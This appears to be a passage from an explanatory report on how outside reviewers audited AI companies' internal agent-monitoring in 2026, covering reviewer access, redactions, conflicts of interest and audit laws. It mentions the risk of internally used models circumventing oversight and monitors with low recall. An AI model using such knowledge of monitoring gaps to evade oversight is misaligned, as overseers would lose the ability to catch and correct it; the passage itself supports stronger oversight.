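Most of these checks require internal records, so what reviewers can verify depends on the access a company gives them. The review that found the gap in Codex monitoring had unusually good access. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes three weeks with OpenAI's code, the monitors' instructions and settings, and internal documentation, plus interviews with about a dozen researchers and engineers. The two reviewers worked on computers that never left the building, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a short summary.

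By contrast, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of that report. Reviewers with only a report can find weak arguments and admitted gaps, but they can't check for themselves what the monitoring covered or plant a test of it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes concluded that the risk was low mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than the safeguards. If that is right, the quality of the monitoring will matter more as models improve.

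Even evaluators with good access may be able to publish little that the public can check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It did not examine monitoring, but its terms are relevant. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the information could help other developers advance faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that six evaluators will spend four months inside OpenAI, under terms that include a similar right to disclose.

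| Review in 2026 | Access | Control over what the public learns |
|---|---|---|
| METR at four companies, February to March | The most capable internal models, with their raw reasoning, and private information about monitoring | Companies could redact their own information or withdraw without any announcement |
| Rein and Kaufman at OpenAI, July to August | Code, monitor settings, documents and staff | OpenAI could redact, and the reviewers could not independently disclose the redactions |
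| Jurkovic and colleagues on Anthropic, October | The internal risk report only | Anthropic could redact or veto, and did neither |
| METR at Anthropic, October | Extensive private evidence | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, and METR could say so |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November | Training, evaluations and internal use, within agreed limits | Apollo can explain the conditions and limits of its work |

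The right to withdraw silently is a particular problem when comparing companies. If a company could leave after seeing unfavourable results, the published reviews might cover only companies with better results. All four companies stayed in METR's pilot, but readers might not have known if a fifth had withdrawn. METR also admits that its need for good working relationships affected how hard it pushed back on redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment.

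Anthropic also tried an internal reviewer that couldn't go to work for a commercial rival. It gave an instance of Mythos 5 wide access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft of its August risk report misrepresented or left out anything. In 24 minutes, the model wrote a review that called the section largely faithful but criticised one part as more reassuring than the full record supported. The review also objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that the model considered among the most informative about the models' alignment. Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair, The Next Web reports. This was a useful check on the wording, but it can't replace an outside review because the reviewer was one of Anthropic's own models, assessing a report about the company's models.

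Financial ties can also compromise outside reviewers. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly. Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that firms in this role shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

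### What the law requires

These reviews were voluntary. In September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising to use independent external auditors. An Illinois law, SB 315, makes audits compulsory from 2028.

An audit requirement doesn't necessarily produce a probability of detection. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish how they manage the risk that a model used internally will circumvent oversight, and how they use third parties to assess their safeguards. It doesn't require a probability of detection, and no other AI law appears to do so. An auditor who checks only whether a company follows its published procedures could approve a monitor with 20% recall if the company had never promised more.

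A stricter rule could require the company to state a detection probability, a time limit and a false-alarm rate for each surface, and to let the auditor choose the seeded tests. Verifying a claim of 99% detection would take about 300 tests per surface if the monitor missed none. Skilled people would need some time to write realistic tests, but the number is small compared with the billion decisions that Anthropic's online monitor analysed in one month.
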